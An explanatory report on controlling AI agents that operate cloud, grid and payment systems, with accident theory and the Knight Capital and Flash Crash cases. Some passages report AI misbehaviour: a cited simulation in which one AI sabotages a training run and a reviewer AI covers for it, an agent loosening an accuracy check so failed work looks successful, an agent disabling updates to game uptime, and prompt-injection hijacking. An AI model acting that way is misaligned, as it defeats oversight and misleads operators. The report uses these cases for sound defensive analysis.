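# Governing AI agents that operate critical infrastructure, cloud control planes and financial systems

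## AI agents, control planes and automatic control: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies have begun to connect agents to live systems, including the accounts that control their cloud servers and the systems that make their payments. A mistake by an agent with that kind of access can delete data, send money or shut down a running service.

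Two AI agents that reason equally well can pose different risks if one has more permissions. For example, two agents at a power station might run on the same model and be assigned to the same generator. The first reads the sensor records, concludes that a bearing is wearing out, and drafts a plan to shut the generator down on Sunday night, replace the bearing, and restart on Monday. An engineer reads the draft. If the plan relies on a faulty sensor, she rejects it and has lost ten minutes. The second agent reaches the same conclusion but has the credentials to carry out the plan, so it shuts the generator down on Sunday night. If the sensor was faulty, the station has lost a generator unnecessarily, perhaps on the coldest night of the year.

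### How an agent acts

A typical AI agent has a model, external tools, outside data, a memory and some way of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text.

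The model only produces text, so a surrounding program carries out the actions. The program gives the model a goal, a description of each available tool and the latest information about the system. The model then outputs a request to use one tool in a particular way. The program sends that request to the system with the agent's credentials, which are the password, key or token that proves the sender has permission. It then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop of observing, choosing and executing runs until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

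An agent's credentials limit what it can do, because the receiving system checks who is asking and what that sender may do, but generally not whether the request is a good idea. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a realistic hypothetical example. A company sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. Removing its permission to delete logs would prevent the deletion whatever the model did, whereas an instruction to leave the logs alone would work only if the model followed it.

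### Four grants of authority

An organisation can give an agent four different amounts of authority over a system.

An agent with *read-only* access can look at data but can't change anything. In its 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a maintenance system of this kind, which reads equipment data and predicts when a machine will need downtime.

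An agent with authority to *recommend* proposes a specific action, and a person who agrees must carry it out. This authority often comes with read-only access, as in the CISA example, but the two carry different risks because someone will act on a recommendation. In a fictional business case for a system meant to spot generator failures 30 days ahead, CISA warns that the operator could replace good equipment too early.

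An agent that may *act after approval* prepares an action and has the means to execute it, but must wait for a person to approve it. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents in finance, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked this way for purchases when it launched in 2025. The protection depends on how carefully the approver checks each action, and there is none if the software only instructs the model to seek approval but doesn't block unapproved actions.

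An agent that may *act alone* carries out actions without waiting for human approval. People may review its work afterwards, and it may still have hard limits, such as a spending cap that a separate system enforces and the agent cannot change.

These grants apply to particular actions, so a single agent usually holds several. The generator agent might read every sensor in the plant, order spare parts once a manager approves, and book technicians' shifts without approval. An outsider told that an agent "has a human in the loop" therefore learns very little without knowing which actions the human sees.

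An agent's permissions can also become riskier after they are granted. Another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre involves a procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made them.

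Calling a system an "agent" does not establish that it can act. Quick and colleagues found that people in finance sometimes use the word for chatbots that only give advice.

### How an action reaches a live system

In cloud computing, customers rent servers, storage and networks from a provider. They manage these resources by sending commands through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. The commands go to the control plane, the part of a cloud or network that creates, configures, routes and deletes resources. The data plane carries users' traffic and data. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data according to rules that the control plane creates and sends out.

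When a customer requests a new server from Amazon's cloud with a single command, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, attaches it to the network, prepares a disk, generates credentials and applies the firewall rules. Deletion commands go through the same interface and are just as short, so an agent with the right credentials can delete a company's database with one call.

AWS also counts listing and describing resources as control-plane actions, so an agent with "control-plane access" may only be able to view resources, not change them. Limiting an agent to the data plane doesn't guarantee safety. Deleting a whole database table is a control-plane action, but an agent with write access in the data plane could destroy the same data by overwriting every record, one at a time.

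In finance, the action is an order or a payment instruction. A trading firm's software sends a broker or an exchange an order, such as to buy 500 shares at no more than $20 each. Automatic checks compare the order with the firm's limits. The exchange's matching engine, a program that pairs buyers with sellers, then fills the order if it finds a match. The firm can cancel the order until it is filled. After that, someone else holds the other side of the trade and may already have acted on it, even though the shares and money usually change hands later (one business day later for most US shares).

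A large bank payment can be final much sooner. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent transfers, a bank instructs a Reserve Bank to debit its account and credit another bank's. Fedwire processes each order individually as it arrives, and the payment is final and irrevocable once the Federal Reserve has credited the receiving bank. An ordinary company has no account at a Reserve Bank, so its agent would send an instruction to the company's bank, and that bank's checks would be the last chance to catch a mistake.

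The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a 2026 note by Sonja Davidovic and Hervé Tourpe, divides a payment into intent, authorization and settlement. These are roughly what the payer wants, whether the payment may go ahead, and the transfer itself. They see a tension between AI models, which are probabilistic, and payment systems, which have to be deterministic. If an agent misjudges intent, the authorization step can still catch the mistake, unless the same agent also authorizes the payment.

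Physical infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures, for example, the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called a set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, to bring the level to the target. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

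Control room staff seldom move valves themselves. They change the set point (the target value), and a central server sends it by cable, radio or satellite to a small computer at the site. That computer then adjusts the valve to reach the target. This saves labour, but the equipment will also act on a bad set point. An AI agent with authority to change set points could therefore cause a flood without understanding how the valves work.

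Language models mostly run at some distance from that equipment. CISA describes industrial networks as a stack of levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and business offices at the top. It says LLMs typically run at the office levels, using data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run further down. An agent at the office levels cannot reach a valve unless someone builds a connection between them.

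### Automatic action is old

This does not mean that a human must approve every action. Infrastructure has depended for decades on conventional automation, and some of it has to act faster than any person can. Conventional automation is software or equipment that follows rules fixed in advance.

The protective relay is the clearest example. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a power line, the current rises to levels that can destroy equipment. A relay monitors the current and, when it passes a preset limit, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. According to PJM's *Relays* (2025), training material from a large US grid operator, the main relay schemes generally operate in about one cycle of the alternating current. At the US frequency of 60 cycles a second, that is roughly 17 thousandths of a second, too short for a person to read an alarm or approve a response.

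Some relays also cut off customers by design. If generation falls well short of demand, the grid's frequency drops, and a deep enough drop can bring down the whole system. PJM expects its member companies to be able to shed 25 to 30 per cent of their peak load, in steps of 5 or 10 per cent, through relays that trip at preset frequencies. These relays disconnect homes and businesses without human approval. Engineers accept this because a system-wide collapse would be worse and because they decided beforehand exactly when the relays would trip.

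Relays do go wrong, and PJM's list of causes ranges from incorrect settings to mice chewing through the control wires. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, divides reliability into dependability, which means that a relay operates when it should, and security, which means that it doesn't operate when it shouldn't. Tightening a setting to improve one can easily weaken the other. But an engineer who suspects a bad setting can look it up, work out what the relay will do at any current, and correct it.

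The equivalent in finance is the trading bot, which Quick and colleagues describe as acting independently within defined boundaries. Relays and rule-based bots are not AI agents in the sense used above. Neither is the small predictive model inside some newer industrial controllers, if it can only sort readings into "normal" and "abnormal" and trigger a fixed response. Its rule came from data, but a person can still list everything it can do.

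### What an AI agent changes

A relay can only open a breaker or leave it closed, whereas an agent with twenty tools can combine them in any order, including orders that nobody considered when granting access to each tool separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime. The agent turns off security updates because they require restarts, which improves the uptime figure while keeping every step within its permissions.

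An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, which leaves some details unstated. A colleague asked to "clean up the unused servers" may know that one that looks idle runs the payroll once a month, but the agent may not. Unlike a relay, an agent also reads emails, web pages and log files as text, so attackers can plant instructions there that it may follow. This is called prompt injection.

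Testing also gives weaker assurance for agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the system. An agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. A thousand successful trials are good evidence about similar situations, but engineers have to extrapolate to predict what the agent will do in others. With a relay, they can calculate the response to a current they have never seen.

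Many operators may run agents on the same model. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of alarm, agents at a dozen companies could make the same mistake at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which units that share a design, software, model or data fail simultaneously. Davidovic and Tourpe's IMF note includes correlated agent behaviour among the risks to payment systems. Shared software caused this problem long before AI, but agents could make it much worse, because companies that bought different control systems from different suppliers could still end up relying on the same model to make decisions.

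An AI agent can be safer than an automatic controller. An agent that can only restart one test server is safer than a badly set relay on a major transmission line. The damage an action does also depends on how far its effects reach, how soon they cause harm and how easily they can be reversed. These depend mostly on the system being acted on.

The evidence on these systems is patchy. Theory can explain why some systems magnify a small error, but not how likely this is. Official investigations of blackouts and market failures draw on records that outsiders never see, but they mainly cover large disasters and almost always involve conventional automation. Cloud operators' incident reports are technically detailed, but the company at fault decides what goes into them. Reports of AI agents damaging live systems are directly relevant, but many rely on one customer's account, and nobody knows how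 many sessions pass without incident for each one reported. Experiments can count both failures and successes, but only in simulated systems where mistakes do no real harm. Usage data and surveys show how much freedom people give their agents, though they often cover one vendor's customers or rely on what respondents say about themselves, and they rarely record damage. Laws and standards show what limits have already been set, which is weak evidence that those limits are right for AI agents, particularly when the rules were written with relays and trading algorithms in mind.

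## Why some automated actions do large or lasting damage

The main theories of how small errors become disasters are all more than 20 years old and are based on accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft, none of which involved an AI agent. The theories still apply to agents because they attribute damage mostly to the structure of the system, which doesn't change when an agent replaces a person or a relay.

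### Accidents that no single failure explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his *Accidents, Normal* (2001), four things failed at the plant. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one failure alone, but together the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

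Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties. *Complexity* means parts interact in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm another, so a fault can spread between steps that seem unrelated. On an assembly line, a stoppage at one point won't combine unexpectedly with a fault at another. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack. The steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and spare capacity exists only where a designer put it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled even though it is easy to understand, because the failure of one part can make others fail.

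Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties. Small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards, and the damage will spread while the operators are still working out what went wrong. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even though they are rare. He recommends abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back, or redesigning them with simpler interactions and more slack.

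The theory gives no estimate of how often this will happen. Perrow says that ordinary component failures are far more common, and he counts neither Chernobyl nor the Bhopal gas leak as a normal accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes at both. He also warns against drawing lessons from disasters alone. Investigators who find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant tend to blame them, but nobody inspects the plants that had both conditions and ran without trouble.

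### The objection from reliable organisations

Some organisations that do hazardous work have very good safety records, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that accidents are inevitable. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini made this case in 1991 after fieldwork at US air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian power utility with a nuclear plant. All three ran complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than organisation theory predicted. Researchers who share this view credit training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level.

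Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers were not tightly coupled. Engineers divided the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The reliability researchers also studied organisations that knew almost everything technical about their work, whereas Perrow's theory is about systems that nobody fully understands.

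This reply is convincing for air traffic control, but if every system with a good record turns out to have been loosely coupled, no record could count against Perrow's theory. The utility's nuclear plant is the hardest case to explain this way, because Perrow based his theory on a nuclear plant. Few people who have assessed the debate are neutral, and Leveson, for example, has her own theory to defend.

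Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow's pessimism, saying that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (backup parts and extra safety devices), which adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or install an interlock that makes a dangerous combination impossible. They don't have to predict every way an accident could start, just as a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever sinks it. A spending cap on an AI agent likewise limits the loss whether the cause was a bad instruction, a malicious email or a flaw in the model.

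### When every part works

An accident can happen even when nothing breaks. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

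The plant lacked a *constraint*, an enforced rule about what the system may do. The software should always have opened the water valve before the catalyst valve. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because the software followed its instructions perfectly. Leveson argues that accidents in general result from missing or badly enforced constraints, and that nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve. Similarly, testing an AI agent on its own might show that it follows its instructions 99.9 per cent of the time, but not whether the system it operates is safe.

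Leveson also describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and saw a signal indicating that it had moved. The signal only showed that power had reached the valve. An AI agent could make the same mistake in a cloud account if it takes "success" to mean that a change is finished when the control plane has only accepted the request. It would then go on to steps that depend on a change that hasn't happened.

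### The operator who is supposed to step in

Many organisations plan to have a person take over when automation goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why this is hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the rare and difficult cases while losing the practice that would help with them. Someone who once ran the process smoothly by hand may, after months of watching a computer do it, overcorrect and make it oscillate.

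Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. To take over, an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, and operators of manual plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control.

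If a computer decides faster than a person, or weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concludes that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. An AI agent can explain its plan in plain English, but the explanation takes time to read and may leave out a crucial fact.

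### Five properties of a consequential action

Perrow and Leveson wrote about whole systems, but deciding what an agent may do requires judging particular actions. Five properties largely determine how much damage a wrong action can do.

*Reach* is how many systems or customers, or how much money, one action can affect before something stops it. Restarting a server affects the people using that server, while changing a shared firewall rule may affect every server behind the firewall.

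*Time to harm* is the time between an action and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo the damage. It may be a fraction of a second on a power line and several hours at a waterworks with full storage tanks.

*Reversibility* is whether someone can return a system to its state before the action, how fast, and at what cost. Restoring the state doesn't always undo the harm. An engineer may be able to reconnect a hospital's power in ten minutes, but by then a patient whose ventilator had no battery may have died.

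*Coupling* is how strongly and quickly trouble in one part of a system causes trouble in others. Tight coupling can turn a local mistake into a cascading failure, in which each failed part adds load to the parts still working or sends them wrong information.

*Common-mode exposure* is how many separate units would fail together because they share a design, software, a model or data.

Buying models from several developers may reduce this exposure less than buyers hope. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that models from different developers still share many weaknesses if they were trained on similar text with similar methods. The paper doesn't measure how many, but it cites a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which one AI system sabotaged a training run that it opposed. A second system, acting as the reviewer, shared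 the objection and declined to report the sabotage.

### Time to intervene and time to harm

Review after the fact prevents harm only if the time to intervene is shorter than the time to harm:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the action < time to harm

Otherwise the control must come before the action. The organisation can withhold the permission, set a hard limit, or require prior approval.

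Bainbridge describes a similar condition for shutting down an industrial process. Manual shutdown works if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is wrong. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

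An automatic stop, such as a protective relay, meets the condition by cutting the time to intervene from minutes to milliseconds. It is still a control set in advance, because someone had to decide what would trigger it.

Prior approval works only for actions that can wait. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) want a person to approve high-consequence actions such as reconfiguring a network to restore service. But they accept full automation, with adequate built-in safeguards, for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. When an action can neither wait for approval nor be corrected in time, limits set in advance are the only protection.

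Operators can easily underestimate how long it takes to intervene. They may count from the first alarm rather than from the agent's action, or assume the response time of a full team on a weekday afternoon. Sometimes there is no alarm. In an example from DeBardeleben, an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation loosens an accuracy check so that the job will finish. The finished job looks like a success. It might take months for a scientist to notice that the results are wrong, and by then other work may depend on them.

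### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, suppose an AI agent takes 500 actions a day, 1 in 10,000 goes wrong, and each wrong action loses $200,000 a minute until something stops it. The agent would take one wrong action every 20 days on average.

If a person takes 20 minutes to stop a wrong action, each one costs $4 million. At an average of 0.05 wrong actions a day, the expected loss is 0.05 × $4 million = $200,000 a day. If a hard limit stops each wrong action after 1 minute, each one costs $200,000, and the expected loss is $10,000 a day. The limit is worth having as long as the interruptions it causes by mistake cost less than $190,000 a day.

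A better model could give the firm the same saving, but only if the error rate fell to 1 in 200,000. The firm could test the one-minute limit in an afternoon. To be 95 per cent confident of that error rate, however, it would need about 600,000 actions in a row without an error, which would take more than three years at 500 a day.

Prior approval is hard to carry out in practice. A single approver working eight hours would have less than a minute for each of the 500 requests and would see a bad one about every 20 days. This is very close to the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge says people cannot do.

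Averages can also hide the worst risk. Suppose 100 firms each run an agent like this, with a person who takes 20 minutes to stop it. Together the firms lose an average of $20 million a day. If the agents' mistakes are independent, they take about five wrong actions on a typical day and 15 or more, costing at least $60 million, on about one day in 12 years.

Now suppose all 100 firms run the same model, and when it fails, it fails at all of them at once. On about one day in 20, the firms lose $400 million in total, and on the other days they lose nothing. The average loss is still $20 million a day, but a loss more than six times as large as the once-in-12-years loss now happens about every three weeks.

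In both cases, each firm's records would show a $4 million loss roughly every 20 days, so a firm could not tell from its own records that it shared a flaw with 99 others. Someone would have to compare the dates of the losses across firms.

Real agents would not all fail at exactly the same time, because firms give them different tasks and data. But the example also assumes that a shared failure harms each firm no more than a separate one. If 100 firms wrongly sold the same asset at once, the price would fall further than if one firm sold alone, and if they all called the same supplier for help, they would probably wait longer than 20 minutes.

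### Is irreversibility the right test?

Some recent writers on AI agents treat irreversibility as the most important of the five properties. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether that cost is physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. They would require human authorisation for any such decision by an AI system. They would also bar AI systems from directly controlling critical resources, such as energy controls and capital accounts, and from expanding their own permissions without outside approval.

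They also argue that rare errors add up. If each of *N* actions has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the hypothetical agent's error rate, if every error were irreversible, that chance would be about 5 per cent in a day and 78 per cent in 30 days.

The formula assumes that errors are independent given the state of the system, and a hidden flaw in a shared model would break that assumption. The chance of at least one loss is also a misleading measure when firms share such a flaw. Among 100 firms with independent errors, the chance that at least one has a loss on a given day is about 99 per cent. If they all fail together, the chance drops to 5 per cent, so this arrangement looks safer even though it is the one with the $400 million days.

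Shu and Wei also offer a theorem that humans keep control if AI systems stay within the three boundaries. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since barring AI systems from irreversible decisions leaves those decisions to humans. It doesn't show that an organisation under pressure to cut costs would keep to the boundaries, and Shu and Wei expect that pressure to erode them. They call the lack of empirical work their most important limitation. They also don't say how high the cost of reversal must be for a decision to count as irreversible.

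Shu and Wei list shutting down critical infrastructure among their irreversible decisions, so an AI system could not disconnect part of a grid without a human's authorisation, even if a two-second delay would black out the rest. Sharma and Pursiainen disagree and would let automation act. Their position fits better with how grids already use protective relays, though an AI agent is much less predictable than a relay. A sensible compromise may be to leave the fastest actions to conventional automation. Both papers offer only argument, with no tests on a working system.

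DeBardeleben proposes a broader test: trust in an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. This is also an argument rather than a finding. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, instead emphasises permitted actions and their overall impact, and reports results from a simulation. In a digital setting, a highly capable searcher made a set of discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Slow authorisation steps cut that advantage to 2.8 times. But the searchers were abstract programs, so the result is weak evidence about agents that operate live systems.

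Ranking actions by irreversibility alone would misjudge the risk of many of them. Sending an email is irreversible but usually harmless. An engineer might correct a bad routing change within an hour, but by then thousands of businesses have lost an hour's sales. Irreversibility matters most when an action also affects many people or systems and leaves little time to intervene.

### Ranking the systems

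The table ranks eight categories of system by how much damage a wrong action could do if an AI agent could act alone across the whole system. Systems rank higher if the harm would happen before a person could respond and would be hard to undo. In close cases, the system where harm would reach further ranks higher. The ranking is a matter of judgement. Perrow discusses the coupling of financial systems, air transport and power grids, while the entries for the other systems rest on general reasoning about how they work.

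Identity and permission systems control who can log in and what each person or program may do. Name and traffic routing translates a web address into a server's location and determines the path to it.

| Rank | System | Reach | Time to harm | Reversibility | Coupling | Common-mode exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and permission systems | Everything that relies on their logins | Seconds to minutes | Settings: quick. Misuse in the meantime: often permanent | Tight | High |
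| 2 | Grid switching and protection | Up to a whole region | Under a second to minutes | Hours to days, longer if equipment breaks | Tight | Medium to high |
| 3 | Trading and payment release | One firm to a whole market | Seconds | Often needs the other party's consent | Tight | High |
| 4 | Backups and deletion | Usually one organisation | Seconds, though people may notice much later | None if no other copy exists | Loose | Medium |
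| 5 | Name and traffic routing | Every service that uses the route | Seconds to minutes | Usually minutes to hours | Tight | High |
| 6 | Air traffic communications | A region's airspace | Minutes | Service: hours. A collision: permanent | Moderate | Medium |
| 7 | Water treatment | A town or city | Usually hours | Operators can flush pipes but not undo illness | Loose while reserves last | Low to medium |
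| 8 | Reporting dashboards | The people who read them | Hours to days | Easy | Loose | Low |

Identity systems come first because they control access to the other systems. An agent that can change permissions could authorize itself to delete backups or release payments, and it might be able to remove its own hard limits. Someone who weighs physical injury more heavily than lost money or data could reasonably put the grid first and move air traffic communications up.

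Deleting the last backup may cause no trouble for months, but it makes every later mistake with the original data permanent. Air traffic communications rank lower than their importance might suggest because the spacing between aircraft gives controllers and pilots time to recover.

A category is only a starting point, because most systems allow both trivial and dangerous actions. Deleting an unused test database matters less than showing a wrong figure on a dashboard that grid operators use to decide how much power to buy. Leveson argues, against a common view, that software that only advises a human can still be critical to safety, because the human acts on what it displays. If a company connects the dashboard directly to the software that places the orders, there may be no human to notice the error.

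## Official investigations of automated failures in finance

Financial regulators can compel a firm to hand over its order records, emails and internal audits, so they can often reconstruct a failure second by second. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and on quotes for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). Investigations like this show more precisely than most other sources how long people took to notice that an automated system was failing.

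Regulators investigate only large failures in this detail, and smaller ones appear mostly as background. These cases therefore can't show how often automated trading goes wrong, or how often a control stops an error before anyone hears of it. Perrow's warning against drawing lessons from disasters alone also applies here. Both firms discussed below settled, so no court tested the findings against them.

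None of the three cases involved an AI agent. The systems that routed, split up or paced the orders were conventional automation.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's loss began with code it had stopped using nine years earlier.

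Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into a series of smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to a different part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

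In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had traded, so the server kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't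 want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

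Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, so those servers began running Power Peg too. This was the kind of rare, difficult case that Bainbridge said automation leaves to people. Knight's staff had no procedure for it and were trying to diagnose it while the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

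The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of $148 million a minute, and lost about 7 cents per dollar. The table gives a rough estimate of what a hard limit would have saved, assuming that the positions grew at a steady rate and that Knight would have lost the same 7 cents per dollar on a smaller total.

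| Hard limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | Just under 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Both assumptions are rough. The positions probably grew faster once the other seven servers joined in, and small positions are usually cheaper to unwind than large ones. A $2 million limit might have interrupted legitimate business, because the account held positions from several sources. But a limit 50 times as high would still have prevented about 98 per cent of the loss.

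The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the episode. That check would have caught only this kind of mistake. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks generated live price quotes from test data. The firm added safeguards to that system without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A limit on total exposure would have applied to both errors. The idea wasn't new to Knight, which already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

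In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

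### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

An automated system can also contribute to a crisis while doing exactly what its user asked, without malfunctioning as Knight's router did. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the Flash Crash. It was written by staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

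The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary of the staff report on the crash. According to the staff, the market was already nervous about European debt that afternoon. Much of the trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

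At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect against a fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm was set to sell at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

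High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, which makes the 9 per cent rule look sensible, but volume also includes contracts that traders pass back and forth. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If some traders then resell the same contracts to each other and the volume doubles, the algorithm will sell 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

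On 6 May, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at very high speed, probably bought many of the first contracts from the algorithm and soon began to sell them. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, that trading alone would have required the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy it dropped to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned during the pause, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then began to rise. The price had dropped 1.7 per cent in the 15 seconds before the pause, so the timing is fairly strong evidence that the pause helped, although one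 event can't show what would have happened without it.

Pauses worked less well in the stock market. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had software that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. This was prudent for each firm, but many of them stopped at about the same time, and a significant number then withdrew from the market altogether. Some of the remaining orders could trade only against placeholder quotes, which firms had posted at absurd prices to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Shares traded for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000.

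The pauses were also uncoordinated. According to the futures exchange's owner, CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling stocks, but orders went to other venues, where prices kept falling. More than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent.

The exchanges and a regulator later agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The cancellations undid much of the worst damage but didn't help anyone who had sold at half the earlier price.

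How much of the crash was due to the selling algorithm is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which had its exchange's reputation to protect, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the company was selling. But volume is a poor measure of the order's importance for the same reason that it was a poor guide for the algorithm. The staff also looked at investors who were not just trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the net sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts, while the net buyers bought only about 50,000. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole gap.

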